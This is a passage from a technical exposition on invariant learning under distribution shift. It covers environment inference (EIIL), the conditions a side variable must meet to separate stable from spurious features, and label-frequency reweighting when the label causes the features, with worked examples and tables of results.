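Inferred groups can work better than real ones because the chance of label 1 at a given colour can differ more between them. Creager and colleagues find that this difference is 0.1 for the environments supplied with Colored MNIST and 1, the largest possible value, for the inferred groups. In their experiment, EIIL reached 68.4% test accuracy with the inferred groups and invariant risk minimization reached 65.5% with the supplied environments, although the gap is about as large as the reported spread of each result.

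### What happens when the stronger feature is the stable one

Lin and colleagues found that EIIL fails on MCOLOR, where colour is the stable feature. The table lists the training accuracies alongside the test accuracies given earlier, in percent.

| Method | Environment labels | Colored MNIST, training | Colored MNIST, test | MCOLOR, training | MCOLOR, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 86.4 | 14.5 | 86.3 | 80.1 |
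| EIIL | no | 72.5 | 67.2 | 74.0 | 17.8 |
| Invariant risk minimization | yes | 71.4 | 66.4 | 84.9 | 84.7 |

The two datasets have the same pooled distribution, which is the situation the impossibility theorem describes. The reference model therefore relies on colour in both, step 2 finds the same groups, and step 3 selects shape. The training accuracies of 72.5% and 74.0% are consistent with this, since a rule based on shape alone is 75% accurate on either training set. The same rule fails in the MCOLOR test, where shape seldom matches the label.

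EIIL thus assumes that the reference model relies on the spurious feature, as Creager and colleagues acknowledge. Their Proposition 1 shows that, for a model that uses only the spurious feature, splitting the data by whether that feature agrees with the label violates invariance as much as possible. They add that this split requires knowing in advance either the spurious feature or a model that extracts it, and that ordinary training will sometimes produce such a model.

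"Environment Inference for Invariant Learning" (EIIL) also tests the assumption by varying the fraction of flipped labels in Colored MNIST, which determines how well shape predicts the label. When more than 20% of labels were flipped, EIIL matched or exceeded invariant risk minimization with the supplied environments. Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than that method but better than ordinary training. Below 10%, shape is the stronger predictor, so ordinary training performed well and EIIL failed. EIIL did well at every noise level when a hand-coded colour classifier replaced the reference model, which indicates that its success depended on the reference model.

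A simulation by Lin and colleagues shows the same dependence. The label agrees with the sign of the stable feature at a constant rate. The spurious feature follows the label at a rate of 99.9% in the first half of a period and at a lower rate in the second half. The table orders the simulation's six settings by the difference between the average spurious rate and the stable rate, and gives mean accuracy over four test environments.

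| Average spurious rate (%) | Stable rate (%) | Difference (points) | EIIL, accuracy (%) | Lin and colleagues' method with time as side variable, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 90 | −5 | 38.4 | 87.5 |
| 90 | 90 | 0 | 50.8 | 86.4 |
| 95 | 90 | 5 | 62.0 | 83.7 |
| 85 | 80 | 5 | 64.9 | 77.9 |
| 90 | 80 | 10 | 68.4 | 76.8 |
| 95 | 80 | 15 | 70.1 | 73.6 |

EIIL's accuracy improves as the spurious feature becomes stronger than the stable one, and falls below 50% when the stable feature is stronger. The method that splits on time outperforms EIIL in all six settings. Time meets both conditions here by construction, so the comparison shows how much a valid side variable helps, but not how often one exists.

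Results on real data are mixed. Lin and colleagues trained models to classify land cover from satellite data outside Africa and tested them in Africa. EIIL reached 64.8%, compared with 58.3% for ordinary training and 66.1% for their own method with location as the side variable. They conjecture that the reference model had learned the spurious features here. When they trained models on older houses to predict the prices of houses built after 1950, EIIL had a mean squared error of 0.96, compared with 0.48 for ordinary training.

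### What Corollary 1 proves about such partitions

As mentioned earlier, Lin and colleagues prove in Corollary 1 that the preserving condition fails when a division of the data can reproduce the label or an index of the examples. Any such division reveals the label, so H(Y | Xv, division) = 0. They assume that every feature adds at least a fixed amount γ of information about the label that other features lack, so at least γ of uncertainty about the label remains given the stable features alone. The penalty on the stable features is therefore at least γ, and their Proposition 1 implies that the method discards some of these features when λ is large enough.

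They apply the corollary to EIIL, but the argument is weaker against EIIL than against a method that searches all divisions for every candidate set of features. EIIL chooses one division using a single frozen reference model, then keeps it. In the running example, that division depends on the label but still meets the preserving condition, since shape matches the label 75% of the time in both groups. The corollary shows that bad divisions are available to EIIL, but which division it chooses depends on the reference model.

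The division by agreement also satisfies the condition only because colour matches both labels equally often. If colour instead matched label 1 in 95% of cases and label 0 in 75%, the average would still be 85%. But among images with shape 1, the share with label 1 would be 79% in the group where colour and label agree and 38% in the other, which violates the condition. Waterbirds, a common test set of bird pictures pasted onto land or water backgrounds, is balanced in its training data, where the background matches the habitat for 95% of the landbirds and 95% of the waterbirds. EIIL raised accuracy there on the worst-performing combination of bird and background from 60.3% to 78.7%, but natural data may not be balanced in this way.

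A simplified version of step 2 can also divide examples by the label itself. This version, described by Creager and colleagues, sorts examples into bins by the reference model's output and maximises the difference between groups within each bin. One of its best solutions puts all examples of one class in group 1 and all examples of the other in group 2. The invariance penalty for every set of features then equals its whole loss, so the penalty ranks the sets exactly as ordinary training does. The original version of step 2 avoids this division in the running example because the effects of scaling cancel to zero within each class.

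On CivilComments, a dataset for detecting toxic online comments, Creager and colleagues divided the comments by whether a reference model classified them correctly. Their tuning procedure selected a reference model that always predicts the same class, so the groups matched the two labels. Accuracy on the worst group still rose from 61.6% to 67.0%. For step 3, they used GroupDRO, a method that concentrates training on the group with the highest loss. GroupDRO does not compare predictors between groups, so it does not need the preserving condition. Here it kept the model from neglecting one class, so the gain is not evidence that the groups revealed anything stable.

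### The defence of environment inference, and later work

EIIL's assumption is often plausible, because networks tend to learn easy cues such as background early in training. Creager and colleagues found that on Waterbirds a reference model trained for one pass through the data worked better than one trained for longer. They also suggest choosing the reference model with validation data that show the kind of shift expected in use, though not the test distribution itself. This is reasonable when such data exist, but it means that pooled features and labels are not enough. They note that their own results are optimistic because they tuned on worst-group validation accuracy, and most applications lack the data to do that.

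Inferred groups can also differ sharply when the data come from a single environment. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves, for a model in which the label produces the spurious feature, that invariance cannot identify the stable features if the spurious relation is the same in every environment. EIIL would still find two very different groups in such data, because step 2 separates the reference model's correct predictions from its errors. The feature that invariant learning keeps would then depend on the assumption about the reference model rather than on any variation in how the data were collected.

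Two more recent methods look for the missing information elsewhere, although neither is framed as a reply to Lin and colleagues. In *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025) describe a circular problem in which finding the spurious relations requires good environments, but choosing good environments requires knowing which relations are spurious. Their method creates environments by transforming the inputs, such as by rotating images or changing the strength of the link between colour and label, and learns which transformations to use. The analyst still has to supply the family of transformations. Choosing a family that varies the link between colour and label already assumes that colour is spurious, which would be wrong on MCOLOR. Matymov and colleagues also state that EIIL needs the underlying causal graph, but EIIL as published takes only features, labels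 and a reference model.

Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026), in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, assume that environment labels are unavailable, because clinical datasets often lack reliable metadata, and they do not infer groups instead. They take features from an outside model, frozen and trained entirely on synthetic images, treat these features as stable, and combine them with the raw scan. During training they hide random parts of this combined input so that the new model cannot rely on the raw scan alone. This avoids the risk of splitting the data into environments that depend on the target label, but the method now depends on the outside model's features being stable, which they check on their own data.

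*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) proposes a check for constructed environments. It takes the information the environments carry about the label and subtracts the information they carry about the predictions of an ordinary model that uses only the features. A remainder near zero indicates that the features account for the link between environment and label. In the running example, the clerk's column leaves a remainder of 0.147 bits when the ordinary model follows colour, so the check flags it. EIIL's groups leave a remainder of zero, because agreement between colour and label carries no information about either one alone. The remainder is zero both on Colored MNIST, where the groups lead to the stable feature, and on MCOLOR, where they lead to the spurious one.

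## Second condition: the variable must shift the spurious association

Suppose we toss a coin for every image and record the result as the side variable. This variable meets the preserving condition, but it only divides the data into two random halves, so we can't learn which associations are spurious by comparing them. The distinguishing condition excludes such variables.

Lin and colleagues state the condition for each spurious feature Xs separately. There must be a function ρ(Z) of the side variable and a constant C > 0 such that

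H(Y | Xs) − H(Y | Xs, ρ(Z)) ≥ C.

The left-hand side is the invariance penalty on that feature alone. In the running example, it is 0.014 bits for colour when Z is the true environment.

This condition needs only one suitable split for each spurious feature, whereas the preserving condition covers every split. The suitable split may differ between features. For example, the year might reveal one spurious feature and the scanner another. If the label still depends on Z once Xs is known, then some group of Z values has a different label distribution from the rest at the same Xs, and separating that group gives a positive penalty. So the condition holds exactly when the label and Z are dependent given each spurious feature alone.

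### When both conditions identify the stable features

Theorem 2 of Lin and colleagues concerns feature selection, where the stable and spurious features are separate columns and the method decides which columns to keep. If both conditions and three further assumptions hold, the true set of stable features has a lower penalized loss than any other set, for a suitable λ.

1. **The model is flexible enough.** For any set of features, the method can find a predictor whose loss is within ε of the lowest possible.
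2. **No other feature hides a spurious one.** When we add any feature to a spurious feature, at least a fraction δ of the spurious feature's penalty remains.
3. **No feature is redundant.** Adding a feature always lowers the best achievable loss by at least γ. An indirect cause of the label that acts only through recorded direct causes violates this, and Lin and colleagues suggest removing such features beforehand.

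The proof compares the true stable set with the two kinds of incorrect feature set. A set that contains a spurious feature has a penalty of at least δC, so a large enough λ rules it out. A set that lacks some stable features may have no penalty, but its prediction loss is higher by at least γ, which rules it out unless the fitting errors multiplied by λ exceed γ. So λ has a minimum that depends on how strongly the side variable shifts the spurious relation, and a maximum that depends on how well the model fits.

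With a perfect fit, the minimum is H(Y)/(δC). In the running example, the penalty on shape and colour together is 0.0123 bits, which gives a minimum of about 81. This is higher than the value needed, about 24, because the proof ignores the loss of the rival set.

The fit has to be very good. Lin and colleagues state that a suitable λ exists whenever ε < Cγδ / (4γ + 2CδH(Y)), which is 0.003 bits in the running example. But their minimum and maximum for λ imply a stricter limit, Cγδ / (4γ + 2Cδ + 4H(Y)), or about 0.0003 bits. At ε = 0.001, no λ works, because it would have to be above 120 and below 24. The theorem still holds for small enough ε, but it covers fewer cases than the stated limit suggests.

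### Why shifting the spurious feature alone is not enough

Lin and colleagues defend the assumption that no feature hides a spurious one by considering the extreme case where it fails. If the stable feature predicts the label perfectly, the loss and the penalty are both zero after colour is added, so neither can be used to identify colour as spurious. They argue that label noise usually prevents this.

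The assumption can also fail when there is plenty of noise. In the example of the clerk who sorted images into two batches by shape, the label is 1 in 35% of one batch and 65% of the other. If colour matches the label 85% of the time in both batches, the label distribution at a given colour still differs between them because their overall label proportions differ. The penalty on colour alone is 0.034 bits, more than twice the penalty from the genuine environments, so the distinguishing condition holds.

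The batch depends only on shape, so once we know shape and colour it gives no further information about the label. The penalty on the shape-colour pair is therefore zero. The pair also has a lower loss than shape alone (0.511 bits against 0.811), so the method keeps colour at every λ. The resulting predictor follows colour whenever the two features disagree, so it fails once the colours are reversed.

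A useful side variable therefore has to change the link between colour and label by some route other than the stable features. Patel's version of this requirement, called descendant activation, is that every set of features containing a descendant of the label, including colour together with shape, must fail the invariance test. This holds if, for each descendant, some environment alters a mechanism on a directed path from the label to that descendant. The genuine environments meet this condition by altering how the label produces colour, but the batches do not meet it.

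### What happens when a spurious relation never changes

Proposition 2 of Lin and colleagues covers a spurious feature whose association with the label stays the same across environments, however the data are split on Z. Adding this feature to the stable ones creates no penalty and improves prediction by at least γ, so the method selects the larger set. Raising the penalty weight λ doesn't change this, because the penalty is zero.

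The proof assumes that two features that are each stable under a split are also stable together, which is not always true. Suppose that colour matches the label 85% of the time in both environments. In one environment, its errors are independent of shape's errors, while in the other, colour is wrong only when shape is also wrong. Shape and colour each have a penalty of zero, but the pair has a penalty of 0.044 bits. The method still fails, because colour alone has no penalty and a lower loss than shape.

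Variation in one spurious feature does not prevent the method from relying on another. Suppose each image also carries a printed stamp that matches the label 85% of the time in every environment, while colour varies as before. With a large enough λ, the method drops colour but keeps the stamp.

### How the algorithm searches for a split

Lin and colleagues do not ask the analyst to choose the split. Their method learns it together with the predictor, by minimising over the predictor and maximising over the split the quantity

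R(ω, Φ) + λ · Σ_k [R_k(ω, Φ) − R_k(ω_k, Φ)].

Here Φ extracts features, ω is the shared classifier on top of them, and ω_k is a separate classifier for environment k.

1. A small network takes the side variable of each example and outputs K weights that add up to 1, one for each environment.
2. The loss R_k is the average loss over the whole dataset, with each example counted in proportion to its k-th weight.
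3. Each separate classifier ω_k minimises its own R_k. The amount by which it beats the shared classifier is the penalty for environment k.
4. The network in step 1 adjusts its weights to raise the total penalty, while the features and the shared classifier adjust to lower the whole objective.

For example, let Z be a day between 0 and 100, and let colour match the label 80% of the time before day 50 and 90% afterwards. The penalty on colour is zero if we split the data into odd and even days, 0.0045 bits if we split at day 25, and 0.0144 bits if we split at day 50. The search therefore moves towards the true boundary. Shape has no penalty under any of these splits, since the preserving condition holds.

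Instead of fitting separate classifiers, the version that Lin and colleagues ran uses the squared slope of each environment's loss with respect to the shared classifier's weights as its penalty, much as IRMv1 does. It also trains in two stages. First the predictor minimises the ordinary loss while the grouping network maximises this penalty. Then the grouping stays fixed, and the predictor trains against the penalty.

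The ideal objective tests each candidate set of features on the split that is worst for it, but the two-stage version tests every candidate on the same split, chosen against a model from ordinary training. If that model relies on colour and does not use the stamp, the split may reveal only that colour is unstable, and the predictor could later rely on the stamp. Their simulations contain a single spurious feature, so they do not test this case. EIIL depends on its reference model in a similar way.

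### An ablation with one informative coordinate

Lin and colleagues' simulation comparing location with the features as the side variable also tests this condition. Their method did well with location and badly with the features. Location is a point in a square, given by two coordinates. The spurious feature follows the label 99.9% of the time in one half of the square and 80% in the other, so the relation varies along only one coordinate. In the four test environments, the spurious feature follows the label 99.9%, 80%, 20% and 10% of the time.

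| Side variable, or comparison method | Preserving condition | Distinguishing condition | Mean test accuracy (%) | Worst test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | holds | holds | 78.8 | 77.3 |
| Coordinate along which the relation varies | holds | holds | 78.8 | 77.2 |
| The other coordinate | holds | fails | 56.3 | 16.8 |
| Features | fails | holds | 59.9 | 26.0 |
| Features and label | fails | holds | 71.1 | 58.9 |
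| *Ordinary training* | – | – | 56.2 | 16.6 |
| *EIIL* | – | – | 71.0 | 58.7 |
| *Invariant risk minimization, true environments* | – | – | 73.2 | 70.0 |

With the informative coordinate, the method comes close to the best accuracy it could achieve, which is the 80% reached by a rule based on the stable feature's sign. Adding the uninformative coordinate does no harm, because the search can ignore it. With the uninformative coordinate alone, the method does about as well as ordinary training, as expected when the penalty is close to zero for every set of features. An analyst who watched only the training loss and the penalty would not notice this failure, because the penalty is also near zero when the method succeeds.

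Splitting on features and label gives almost the same result as EIIL, as expected, since both can group examples by whether the spurious feature matches the label. These groups help here because the spurious feature is stronger than the stable one, which is when EIIL works well.

### How many environments are enough

A two-way split can reveal any single spurious feature, so Theorem 2 sets no minimum number of environments. The theorem applies when the method keeps or drops whole features. A method that learns its own features can also combine them, and a combination may be stable even though none of the features in it are.

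Suppose two spurious features each equal a multiple of the label (0 or 1) plus independent noise of the same variance. The multiples are 1 and 3 in environment 1, and 3 and 1 in environment 2. Each feature's relation to the label differs between the environments, but the sum of the features is four times the label plus noise in both. A representation that consists of the sum therefore incurs no invariance penalty and predicts well. If both multiples are −1 in a later environment, the sum will on average be lower when the label is 1 than when it is 0, the reverse of the relation in the first two environments.

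A third environment with multiples 2 and 2 would not help, because the two features again sum to four times the label. One with multiples 2 and 4 would help, because no weighted sum of the features then has the same relation to the label in all three environments. In general, E environments give E − 1 equations for the weights, so with d spurious features of this kind we need at least d + 1 environments, and the differences between their multiples must point in d independent directions. A date cut into fifty periods supplies only one useful direction if the spurious relations all drift along the same line.

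Arjovsky and colleagues have a condition of this type for linear models, which they call linear general position. Lin and colleagues restate it and use it to extend their result from selecting features to learning linear combinations. The input has d dimensions, the learned representation has rank r (it keeps r independent combinations of the inputs), and there are K environments. The condition requires

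K > d − r + d/r

and, for every non-zero vector x, that the K vectors

q_k = E_k[X Xᵀ] x − E_k[X ε]

span more than d − r dimensions. Here E_k is the average in environment k and ε is the noise in the label.

Let x be the difference between the learned coefficients and the true ones. If the shared classifier is optimal in every environment, the representation must map every q_k to zero. A representation of rank r maps only a (d − r)-dimensional space to zero. If the q_k span more dimensions than that, the representation cannot map them all to zero, so x must be zero.

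With 10 input dimensions, the condition requires at least 8 environments for a representation of rank 5, 14 for rank 2 and 20 for rank 1. It is sufficient but not necessary, so fewer environments may be enough. A side variable with two values can meet it only if the representation has full rank, and the same is true of the two groups that Lin and colleagues use by default. They acknowledge that they have no guarantee for general nonlinear features and note that the problem is open even with known environments.

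Adding groups does not help if they have the same spurious rates as existing groups. In another simulation by Lin and colleagues, four blocks of the square had spurious rates of 99.9%, 99.9%, 70% and 70%, with a stable rate of 90%. Invariant risk minimization with the four true blocks reached 82.2% accuracy in the worst test environment, against 87.2% for the learned split, which merged the duplicate blocks. They conjecture that the duplicates explain the gap. This is probably only part of the explanation, because invariant risk minimization still did worse when all four rates were different, with 83.8% against 86.3%.

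### Which changes reveal the causes

Invariant causal prediction needs environments that rule out the sets of features that omit a cause. Peters and colleagues give sufficient conditions for finding all the causes in linear models with Gaussian noise. Each of these changes is enough, if the label's own mechanism stays the same:

- For every variable other than the label, some environment fixes that variable alone at a value different from its usual mean.
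- For every variable other than the label, some environment alters that variable's noise alone, by changing its scale or shifting it.
- A single additional environment alters the noise of all the variables other than the label at once, each by its own random amount.

The third case is closest to a change in a metadata variable such as site or period, since a new site may change many things slightly. Two environments are enough in this case, but the changes must be unrelated to one another.

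Interventions that fix variables at their usual means can fail to reveal the causes. Peters and colleagues give an example in which the label is X2 + X3 plus noise, and X3 is −X2 plus noise with the same distribution as X2. One environment has no intervention, another sets X2 to 0, its mean, and a third sets X3 to 0. Although both causes are intervened on, the label has the same distribution in all three environments, so the empty set passes and the method finds no causes.

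If every other cause of the label has a direct arrow into one particular cause, an environment that changes only that cause is almost always enough to identify every cause. Changing an effect of the label rules out only that effect as a cause, and changing a variable unrelated to all the others gives no information about the causes.

### What remains when variation is partial

Patel distinguishes descendant activation from parent activation, which requires every set that omits a direct cause to fail the invariance test. Either condition can fail while the other holds, and the consequences differ between the two families of methods.

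If parent activation holds and descendant activation fails, every passing set contains all the direct causes. Some passing sets also contain effects of the label, but the set of direct causes passes too, so the intersection is exactly the direct causes. In the batches sorted by shape, for example, the only sets that pass are shape alone and shape with colour. Invariant causal prediction therefore correctly returns shape, whereas the penalty method keeps colour as well.

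The reverse happens in the running example with its true environments, where the penalty method finds shape and invariant causal prediction returns nothing. An analyst should therefore look for a side variable that alters the label's effects if they plan to use a penalty method, or its causes if they plan to use invariant causal prediction.

If neither requirement holds, invariant causal prediction still avoids false causes but may return nothing. In Patel's simulations, the overlap between the returned set and the true causes (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.41 when parent activation held, 0.15 when it held weakly and 0.03 when it failed. As the overlap fell, the method moved towards returning nothing rather than wrong features.

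Parent activation can fail even when every cause shifts. If the label mechanism levels off at high values, a large shift in one cause can push the mechanism into its flat region, where changes in the other causes no longer affect the label. Patel notes that data cannot rule out such cancellations.

### How large the shift must be

The theorems above assume unlimited data, so any shift is large enough. With finite data, the size of the shift determines how many examples we need.

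*Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* gives the clearest account of this condition. Its method assigns a probability to every set of features. For each example, it multiplies a set's probability by a ratio, which is the probability of the observed label under a model fitted to all environments divided by its probability under a model fitted only to that example's environment. For a stable set, the two models agree in the long run and the ratio is 1. For other sets, the ratio is below 1 on average. The paper proves that the probability of wrong sets shrinks exponentially, with an exponent proportional to the number of examples times the average gap between the two models for the wrong set with the smallest gap.

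When the environments are equally large, this gap equals the invariance penalty. For colour in the running example, each observation therefore shifts the odds towards shape by 0.0144 bits on average. If we know the probabilities exactly and start from equal odds, the odds are typically about 2.7 to 1 after 100 examples and about 20,000 to 1 after 1,000. In practice we would need more examples, because estimating the probabilities adds error.

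The penalty is roughly proportional to the square of the shift. If colour matched the label 82.5% and 87.5% of the time instead of 80% and 90%, the penalty would be 0.0036 bits, a quarter of the original. Reaching the same odds would take four times as many examples.

Patel proves a similar result for invariance tests, which requires every unstable set of features to differ from stability by more than a margin that depends on the estimation error. In simulations with four causes and five environments, a preliminary step kept ten of the 1,000 features. With 500 examples per environment, the test wrongly accepted 0.8 single features on average, which was enough to make the intersection of the accepted sets empty. With 2,000 examples per environment, it wrongly accepted none.

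### Coarse, noisy and additional side variables

Changing a side variable affects the two conditions differently. If Z meets the preserving condition, any function of Z does too, so an analyst may replace dates with years or hospitals with regions. Z also still meets the condition after adding random noise that is independent of everything else, because the noisy version gives no information about the label beyond what Z gives.

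Merging environments can remove the shift in the spurious association that invariant learning relies on. Suppose colour matches the label 80% of the time at one hospital, 90% at a second hospital of the same size and 85% at a third. If we merge the first two into one region and leave the third as another, colour matches the label 85% of the time in both regions, and the penalty for relying on colour disappears. Merging hospitals with the same spurious association loses none of this variation.

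Noise in the variable weakens the condition gradually. In the table, the two environments of the running example keep their true proportions, but some records, chosen at random, have the wrong environment label.

| Wrong environment records | Colour matches label, by recorded group | Penalty on shape (bits) | Penalty on colour (bits) | λ above which shape beats colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80%, 90% | 0 | 0.0144 | 14 |
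| 10% | 81%, 89% | 0 | 0.0091 | 22 |
| 25% | 82.5%, 87.5% | 0 | 0.0036 | 57 |
| 40% | 84%, 86% | 0 | 0.0006 | 356 |
| 50% | 85%, 85% | 0 | 0 | none |

With unlimited data, a larger λ makes up for any error rate below 50%, but this fails with limited data because λ also multiplies the small penalty that estimation error adds to shape.

Merging groups can still be worthwhile. Peters and colleagues describe a trade-off between identifying causes and statistical power, since fewer environments rule out fewer sets but each contains more examples. They suggest keeping environments separate when each has enough data, or trying several groupings and adjusting the significance level for the additional tests. The Bayesian paper also recommends merging similar conditions when each has few examples, and it merges all the gene perturbations in its own application. Several sets may remain plausible after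 merging, so the paper advises reporting each feature's probability of being stable rather than choosing one set.

Adding a second side variable can raise but never lower the largest penalty that a split can place on a spurious feature. The same is true for a stable feature, whose largest penalty stays at zero only if the combined variables meet the preserving condition. Two variables that each meet this condition separately may fail it together. When Lin and colleagues supplied more annotations on a dataset of faces, their method's accuracy rose, but the analyst has to be able to defend each added variable.

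### Metadata as a proxy for the true environment

Often the circumstances that change the spurious relation go unrecorded, and the metadata give only indirect evidence of them. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) treats the environment as a hidden variable that shapes the data, and the recorded source, such as country or camera, as a noisy effect of it. In its example of bird photographs from Portugal, Spain and Iceland, Portugal and Spain may have nearly the same birds in the same surroundings, which makes them two sources but one environment, while Iceland may be a different one. Sampling equally from every country would then overrepresent the shared environment.

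One method uses the sources of unlabelled images to decide which images to label. It averages the model's uncertainty over each source's unlabelled images and requests labels from the sources with the highest averages. The stated reason for averaging is that a model that relies on a spurious feature can be confidently wrong about individual images, which makes single-image uncertainty a worse signal. In the reported experiments, this method improved accuracy across subpopulations. It comes with no guarantee that the sources separate stable from spurious features, and it does not need one because it only chooses what to label.

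If the source depends only on the hidden environment and chance, it gives no further information about the label once the environment is known. For any set of features, the penalty from splitting on the source then can't exceed the largest penalty from splitting on the environment. So if the environment is valid, the source also meets the preserving condition, but it may be too weak a proxy to reveal the spurious features.

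This holds only if the recording errors are unrelated to the label. Suppose a database fills in missing site codes with site 1, and codes go missing more often for very ill patients. Ill patients are then overrepresented in the site 1 records, so the recorded site predicts illness even among patients with the same stable features. The recorded site can therefore fail the preserving condition even if the true site meets both conditions.

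## When the label causes the features

Both conditions, as stated so far, assume that the stable features cause the label. In many tasks, the label causes the features instead. For example, a disease produces the damage visible in a scan, and a film's genre shapes the wording of its plot summary. Researchers call such tasks anti-causal because the model predicts a cause from its effects.

*Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (Jiang and Veitch, 2022) points out that invariant causal prediction cannot help if the label causes every recorded feature, because the set of direct causes it looks for is then empty. The way the label produces its effects can still be stable, for example the way a disease produces its signs. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) uses the example of a system that screens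 photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a condition that damages the eye's blood vessels. The system's performance differed across eleven clinics in Thailand, possibly because of room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of dilating eye drops. These factors alter the photograph but not how often the disease damages a vessel.

### A change in label frequency alone

Suppose 75% of ill people and 25% of healthy people show a certain sign in the photograph. Half of clinic A's patients are ill. Clinic B takes referrals, and 80% of its patients are ill. The cameras and the disease are the same at both clinics. The table gives the number of patients per hundred.

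| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, sign present | 37.5 | 60 |
| Healthy, sign present | 12.5 | 5 |
| Ill, sign absent | 12.5 | 20 |
| Healthy, sign absent | 37.5 | 15 |
| Chance of disease if the sign is present | 37.5 / 50 = 0.75 | 60 / 65 = 0.92 |
| Chance of disease if the sign is absent | 12.5 / 50 = 0.25 | 20 / 35 = 0.57 |

The same sign supports different predictions at the two clinics, so the clinic fails the preserving condition even though the process that produces the sign is the same at both. Statisticians call this label shift or prior shift. The sign is three times as common among ill people as among healthy ones, so by Bayes' rule, seeing it triples the odds of disease, from 1 to 3 at clinic A and from 4 to 12 at clinic B.

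If the clinics supply equal amounts of data, the results are the same as for the site that discarded three quarters of its label-0 images, because that also raised the frequency of label 1 to 80%. The invariance penalty is again 0.056 bits on the sign and 0.041 bits on a colour cast that matches the label 80% of the time at A and 90% at B, and the penalised method again prefers colour at every λ.

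### The replacement condition

The preserving condition came from applying the local Markov property to the label, whose parents were the stable features. Here the label is the parent, so the property applies to the features instead. Given the label, they are independent of everything they do not influence, provided that nothing else links the two. The condition on the side variable becomes

Xv ⊥ Z | Y,

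which means that among examples with the same label, the stable features have the same distribution at every value of Z. In the example, 75% of ill patients show the sign at both clinics. The distinguishing condition changes in the same way, and now requires every spurious feature to depend on Z among examples with the same label.

Bayes' rule connects the old condition to the new one:

P(Y | Xv, Z) = P(Y | Z) · P(Xv | Y) / P(Xv | Z).

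The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1. So if the replacement condition holds, the prediction can vary with Z only through the label frequency P(Y | Z). If that frequency is constant, the preserving condition also holds.

This is why causal direction didn't matter in the running example. Its labels are balanced in both environments, and shape matches the label 75% of the time whether shape causes the label or the label causes shape. Wang and Veitch observe that either direction also explains the data in a two-variable version of Colored MNIST, as long as the label frequencies stay the same.

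Once something shifts the frequencies, the direction matters a great deal. In the table, X1 is the stable feature and X2 is a spurious effect of the label. The middle column uses the preserving condition, and the last column uses the replacement condition.

| Arrow involving Z | Example | X1 causes the label | The label causes X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z → Y | clinic that attracts more ill patients | fails | holds |
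| Y → Z | column in which a clerk types the label | fails | holds |
| Z → X1 | camera too coarse to show the sign | holds | fails |
| X1 → Z | batches sorted by the stable feature | holds | fails |
| X2 → Z | folders sorted by colour | fails | holds |
| Z → X2 | scanner that tints the image | holds | holds |

Five of the six verdicts reverse. The reversal helps little for the first two variables, because the spurious feature is also independent of them given the label, so they can't be used to identify which feature to drop. The folders sorted by colour are more useful. Once the analyst weights the data to balance the labels in each folder, an image of colour 1 has label 1 with probability 0.70 in one folder and 0.93 in the other, while the corresponding probability for shape is 0.75 in both. Under the preserving condition, colour looked perfectly stable across the same folders.

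Recording devices need more care as environment labels when the label causes the features. A camera that hides vessel damage changes how often that damage is visible in images of ill patients, and this frequency has to stay the same across environments. *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (2025) uses a causal graph in which both the label and the environment influence the image, and it keeps only features that are independent of the environment given the label.

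### Correcting for label frequency

Wang and Veitch adapt invariant risk minimization by weighting each example in environment e by P0(Y)/Pe(Y), where Pe is the label frequency in that environment and P0 is any fixed reference frequency. The expected weighted loss of a predictor in environment e is then

Σ_y Pe(y) · [P0(y)/Pe(y)] · (average loss among examples with label y) = Σ_y P0(y) · (average loss among examples with label y).

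Under the replacement condition, the average loss among examples with a given label does not depend on the environment, and Pe has cancelled. The expression is therefore the same in every environment, so the best predictor is too.

With a balanced reference, an ill patient at clinic B gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and a healthy patient gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The 60 ill patients with the sign then count as 37.5 and the 5 healthy ones as 12.5, so the chance of disease given the sign returns to 0.75 and the penalty on the sign returns to zero. The penalty on colour returns to 0.014 bits.

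Balancing the classes when collecting the data has the same effect. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) did this in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* with 87,533 film descriptions that a model had to classify as thriller or romance, a task they treat as anti-causal. They planted shortcuts in the text, varied their strength between two training environments and reversed them in the test data. Plain invariant risk minimization beat ordinary training on this task and on their two causal tasks, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points across all tasks and shortcuts.

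The weighted model still predicts for a population with the reference frequency. At clinic B it gives a patient with the sign a 0.75 chance of disease when the true chance is 0.92. It classifies 75% of B's patients correctly, fewer than the 80% a doctor would get right by calling everyone ill. Wang and Veitch show that the loss can grow only in proportion to the change in label frequency, so a move from 50% to 80% can multiply it by at most 1.6. They think large changes are uncommon in practice.

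An analyst who knows the frequency of illness at a new site can correct the odds directly. Sometimes the analyst can work it out without labels. If 65% of patients at the new site show the sign, and 75% of ill people and 25% of healthy people do, then the share of ill patients is (0.65 − 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.80. This works only if the replacement condition also holds at the new site.

### Which objectives match which graph

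Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) began this line of work in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. They required each prediction to stay the same if some nuisance factor, such as the tone of a review, had been different and everything else the same. Nobody can observe that directly, so they used the causal graph to derive the independence condition that such a predictor must satisfy in ordinary data. The condition depends on whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label.

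Their nuisance factor differs from an environment. For reviews, the factor might be the score and the environment might be the website that published them. A predictor can reasonably use review quality even if quality differs between websites. Wang and Veitch therefore redid the derivation for environments. They assume that environments differ only in a hidden common cause of the label and the nuisance factors, and prove that exactly three families of graph fit this assumption. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) sorts common learning objectives by the independence they enforce. The table combines this classification with the three graph families.

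| Causal structure | Example | What stays the same in every environment | Matching objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label causes the stable features | disease and retinal photograph | the features, given the label | C-MMD, CDANN, invariant risk minimization with label weights |
| The stable features cause the label, and the hidden cause reaches the label only through them | disease and a battery of medical tests | the label, given the features | invariant causal prediction, invariant risk minimization, VREx |
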